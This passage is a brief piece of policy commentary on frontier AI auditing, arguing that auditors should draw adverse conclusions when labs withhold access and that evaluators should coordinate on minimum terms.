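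*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and say so. A lab could then no longer improve its report by hiding records. The rule would be unfair to a lab with a real security concern that it couldn't explain publicly, so someone independent would have to hear its reasons in private.

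Evaluators would find it easier to insist on such terms if they acted together, and the forum's letter gives them a common minimum. A lab could still turn to less demanding evaluators, as the Pentagon turned to more compliant outlets, but it would find it harder to pass them off as independent if customers, insurers and governments asked who could block the report.
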